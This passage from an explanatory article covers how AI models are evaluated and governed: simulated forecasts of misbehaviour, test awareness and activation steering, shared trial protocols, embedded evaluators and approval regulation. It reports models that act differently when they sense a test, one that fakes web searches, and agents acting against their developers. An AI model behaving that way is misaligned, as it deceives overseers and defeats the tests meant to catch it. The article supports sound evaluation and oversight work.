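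The method also produces forecasts that the developer can check after release by running the same graders on real conversations. Where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate did change by at least half, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

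The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real software, which engineers may be able to fix.

The conversations also come from people using an earlier model, so they can't include requests people will make only once a better model exists. This limitation is harder to remove. And a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The method is much better suited to estimating how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use than to finding the most harm it could do.

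Outside researchers usually lack such records, but they can use public ones. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is small enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that open-weight models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Evaluators who write their own scenarios may therefore need to think more about the task than the setting. A convincing company name and email archive may achieve little if nobody would give an AI that task.

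### Examining the model's internal workings

Evaluators with access to a model's weights can look for awareness without asking about it. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair suggested a real user and the other suggested an evaluator. They then calculated the average difference:

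v = (1/16) × Σ (activations for real-use prompt − activations for test prompt)

The closer a new prompt's activations lie to the direction v, the more the model represents the prompt as real use. This measure separated test questions from real conversations in all six open-weight models, with AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of test awareness. The internal measure also predicted very poorly which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, so evaluators can't substitute either measure for the other.

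Evaluators can also change a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua et al. (2026, *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*) trained a model to add harmless annotations to its code more often in tests than in real use. They then suppressed the model's internal signal that it was being tested, which made it behave in tests as it would in real use. This is good evidence that the method can work, because they knew what the correct result was. But they had created the difference themselves, and a difference that arises in ordinary training may be harder to remove.

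An Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that suppressing one such signal in a commercial model moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random changes to the activations had much smaller effects, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the increase. Awareness seems to have made the model look safer in that audit, the opposite of what Hsu and Arnesen found. An evaluator therefore can't correct other results by assuming that awareness always biases them in one direction.

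Strong interventions can damage a model's answers. Heidari and colleagues found that one model returned empty responses at some settings. Outside evaluators also can't use these methods on a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its internal workings.

### Testing again after release

Testing after release can reveal new abilities and differences between how a model behaves in tests and in real use. The UK AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Developers can also turn failures in real use into new tests. OpenAI did this after incidents with an agent that worked on long tasks inside the company, and reports that improving results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. OpenAI also made other changes to its safeguards, which may explain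 some of the improvement.

How soon to test again depends partly on the safety margin. If better elicitation adds about one point a month to a hazardous-capability score, a seven-point margin will last about seven months, and the developer should repeat the test well before then. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing access. But it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded, so an open-weight model needs a larger margin from the start.

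## Who would run a common testing protocol for competing developers?

A trial of models from several companies would need someone to choose the tasks, recruit the participants and decide who sees the results. Competitors such as OpenAI and Anthropic would be unlikely to leave those decisions to each other. Drug companies also compete, yet several of them supplied drugs to I-SPY 2, a trial sponsored by a nonprofit organisation.

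### What holds a shared drug trial together

The FDA defines a "master protocol sponsor" as the person or organisation that starts a master protocol and takes responsibility for it. The sponsor can be separate from the companies developing the drugs. Companies that share a control arm have to accept the same control treatment and main measurements, because a company can't use control patients whose outcomes weren't measured the way it needs.

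The sponsor should appoint an independent data monitoring committee to review interim results. It may also appoint a second committee to judge whether each patient has reached an endpoint. The sponsor should agree with the FDA in advance on who can see which data. The FDA also encourages data-sharing agreements, since a side effect of one drug may help explain a reaction to another that works in a similar way.

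Drug companies accept all this largely because they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Since 1962, the law has required evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works. A company that joins a master protocol is therefore sharing the cost of a trial it would probably have to run anyway. An AI developer can usually release a model without any trial, so joining one adds expense and the risk of unfavorable results.

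### How one result can reveal another

Even a well-run committee can reveal results by accident. The FDA gives the example of a trial in which researchers analyse each drug after a set number of events, such as deaths. Suppose two drugs enter on the same day with groups of equal size, and the researchers analyse each drug when its patients and the shared control group have had 200 deaths between them. The first drug reaches that total with 80 deaths among its patients and 120 among the controls, and the researchers announce that it extends life. The second drug's total is still below 200, so fewer than 80 of its patients have died. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that the second drug probably extends life too. Patients might then refuse to join the control group, or leave it.

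If the event being counted is a good outcome, such as recovery, one treatment's failure reveals the other's likely result. An AI study is more likely to leak results this way, because the event would be finishing a task. Suppose two rival models enter together and share a control group, and researchers analyse each model when its users and the controls have finished 100 tasks between them. The first model's users finish 52 and the controls 48, and the researchers report no clear benefit. The second model hasn't reached its analysis, so its users must have finished fewer than 52, and its competitors learn that it probably doesn't help much either. Its users may then stop trying, or open a different chatbot at home.

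Analysing every model after a fixed number of participants would prevent this leak, but not the one described earlier, in which somebody combines a published control result with a pooled success rate. AI developers may not need the pooled rate. If participants reach a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can read their conversations and estimate how many succeeded, whereas a drug company can't observe patients taking its tablets in this way. Once the researchers publish a rival's result, including a 20% success rate among the shared controls, the developer can estimate its own model's uplift and perhaps withdraw before anyone else sees the result.

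The sponsor could run a fixed copy of each model itself, or use contracts to bar companies from reading the participants' conversations. It could also keep the control results secret until every overlapping arm has finished, but a platform trial nearly always has another arm open. The monitoring committee would need an exception to this secrecy for evidence that a model is dangerous.

### Government institutes and the EU code

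The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already do part of a trial sponsor's job. In late 2024, the two institutes (the American one was then called the AI Safety Institute) jointly tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards, and compared the model with others, including OpenAI's. The institutes can therefore give competing companies' models the same tasks, but they have relied on developers' cooperation, and neither issues licences for models.

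The EU has more legal power but less of a common test. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to assess severe risks before they put a model on the market, to report to the EU's AI Office, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. The AI Act, which underlies the code, allows the European Commission to fine providers and, if necessary, to restrict or withdraw a model. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could both comply after using different tasks, participants and thresholds. Nobody could then compare their results the way researchers compare two drugs tested against the same control group.

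### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest thing to a master protocol across AI companies was a pilot in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw reasoning. METR followed the same process for all four companies over the same month. It did not need a control group of people because it was assessing the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

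In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. The update also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

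The terms differ considerably, even between two evaluators at the same company:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
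| Publication | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication, although the company did not redact anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given up that power for the new team.

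METR has already published a conclusion unwelcome to a developer. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

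That is a reasonable commercial worry, and drug companies keep secrets from one another too. But the FDA sees a drug company's confidential data before deciding whether the company can sell the drug. No agency had to examine Anthropic's redacted evidence before the company could carry on. METR could at least disclose that the redactions existed and describe which conclusions depended on them.

OpenAI's programme has drawn more criticism because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects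 to deepen the relationships. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce is taking no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted version of its report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual restriction on Apollo Research, which can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence about itself. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

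Evaluators embedded in a company can find dangers that a shared trial would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally, so testing the finished model comes too late. A shared trial would still be needed to measure how much a released model helps people, compared with a rival or with no model. Embedded evaluators could make that trial more trustworthy by checking that the company had submitted the same model it sells and had not trained it on the trial's tasks.

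### Pledges and audits

A voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 may produce more outside scrutiny. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. If each company hires its own auditor and writes its own standards, the six audits could be impossible to compare. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

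Illinois has the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A yearly audit can reveal whether a company has neglected its safety procedures, but the company may release several models between audits.

| Arrangement | What it could contribute to a master protocol | What is missing |
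|---|---|---|
| UK and US institutes | Independent testers and common tasks | Power to make companies join |
| EU code and AI Act | A regulator with legal powers | Common endpoints and thresholds |
| METR's pilot with four companies | One process, run over the same month | A lasting commitment, and a control group |
| Embedded evaluators | Access to models and internal records | Equal terms and full publication |
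| White House accord | Six companies' agreement to hire auditors | Legal force and a common standard |
| Illinois audits | A regular legal duty | Any comparison between models |

None of these arrangements includes a shared control group, or a committee that sees several companies' results as they accumulate and decides when to release them. A government institute is probably the best sponsor, because it doesn't sell models and has experience testing several companies' models. It should not also decide the monitoring committee's verdicts, since a government may want its own country's companies to do well.

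### Should models need approval?

If drug companies join shared trials because they need approval, governments could require approval for AI models too. Under approval regulation, a company can't sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has accepted the results of experiments on it.

In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, proposed that regulators borrow from the FDA's treatment of new and risky products, with checks throughout a model's life and approval at important stages. Developers would have to demonstrate safety, and evaluators would get the access they need to check. The FDA's history is good evidence that such a rule can make companies pay for trials, but weaker evidence that the trials would be informative for a product with no single use.

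*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) sets out a design for regulating only the largest AI projects. A company would need approval before a large training run and again before deployment, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Drug regulation has no close equivalent to the first approval, though the FDA's permission to begin testing a drug in people has a similar purpose. Salvador expected it to be difficult to set the requirements for deployment, run reliable experiments, and exempt safe models without too much paperwork. The regulator would also have to stop companies from deploying models without permission.

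Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that simply copying the FDA's system would suit frontier models. One reason is that the product is hard to define, since a model's abilities can change after approval. Reviewing every change as a new product would leave the regulator with a constant backlog, but without any new reviews, its approval would soon cover abilities it had never tested.

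Carpenter and Ezell also point to harms whose probability nobody can estimate, whereas drug regulators can count side effects in earlier trials of similar drugs. AI may also harm people who never used the model, for example if one person's use of it leads to an epidemic. Several companies may share responsibility for one product. Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests, so a voluntary master protocol is a sensible first step.

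Regulating uses rather than models would avoid much of the difficulty of defining the product. A medical regulator could judge a diagnostic chatbot, and an employment regulator could judge a hiring tool. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that a model can't be judged apart from its uses. But no agency licenses the use of a model to make a pathogen, so approving uses alone would not cover the most severe harms.

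More recently, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest regulating the large companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models, so that the regulator doesn't have to decide where one model ends and the next begins. This approach suits audits and embedded evaluators, but a well-managed company can still build a model that gives novices dangerous help. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, prefer to make society more resilient to misuse. They fear that attempts to restrict powerful models to a few licensed companies would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

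In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This resembles drug approval, except that the burden of proof appears to fall on the government rather than the company. Suppose a trial estimates a model's uplift at between −2 and 15 percentage points, and the acceptable limit is 10. Under an approval rule, the company can't release the model because it has failed to show that it is safe. If the government has to show that the risk is unacceptable, the same inconclusive result lets the release go ahead.

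Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the blocking power but expects disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's whole plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks has a point about cost, since a large company can afford a trial more easily than a start-up. A shared protocol would reduce that advantage by letting a newcomer pay for one arm instead of a whole study, but only if the established companies could not set the terms of entry.

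### Would there be time?

Money is a relatively small obstacle. If six companies each entered one model at the same time, the square-root rule implies that a shared study could match the laboratory trial's precision for every model with about 455 people, compared with 918 across six separate studies. The laboratory trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, the shared study would cost $5.6 million, or less than $1 million per company. The actual cost would probably be lower because many of the costs are fixed.

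Getting six models to start together is harder. If the sponsor opened a trial every six months, a model finished on a random date would wait three months on average for testing to begin. Few developers would voluntarily delay a release that long. Letting each model enter when it is ready would avoid the wait, but the models would share fewer controls.

A platform trial can move quickly once it exists. RECOVERY enrolled its first patients in March 2020 and announced the dexamethasone result in June. It was helped by an epidemic that filled hospitals with eligible patients and by an endpoint measured within 28 days. A sponsor of AI trials would need to have tasks, laboratories and volunteers ready before each model arrived.

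A proposal in Amodei's essay could provide the time. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. The laboratory trial gave participants eight weeks, which would leave four days for everything else in a 60-day wait and 34 days in a 90-day one. A 90-day wait might therefore just be enough for a trial whose participants were already recruited, while 60 days would suit shorter studies. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version, which allows time for little more than automated tests.

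But the wait restricts only research on new models. Under the proposal, a company could sell the model to the public on the first day, before a trial of its dangers had properly started. Companies and regulators would also have to agree on which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

Most critics object that the delay is too short. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only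 slightly worse. Both sets of estimates come from models of AI progress built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they are not independent.

Lifland thinks safety will require many years of slower development, and therefore an agreement with China, whereas Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

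These are strong objections to the wait as a way of postponing superintelligence, but they matter less if its purpose is to give a trial time to finish. A result on day 80 can change what a company does next, even if the wait barely affects the long-run pace of research. Someone would need the authority to act on a bad result before day 90, and Amodei's proposal would allow a qualified agency to extend the wait substantially.
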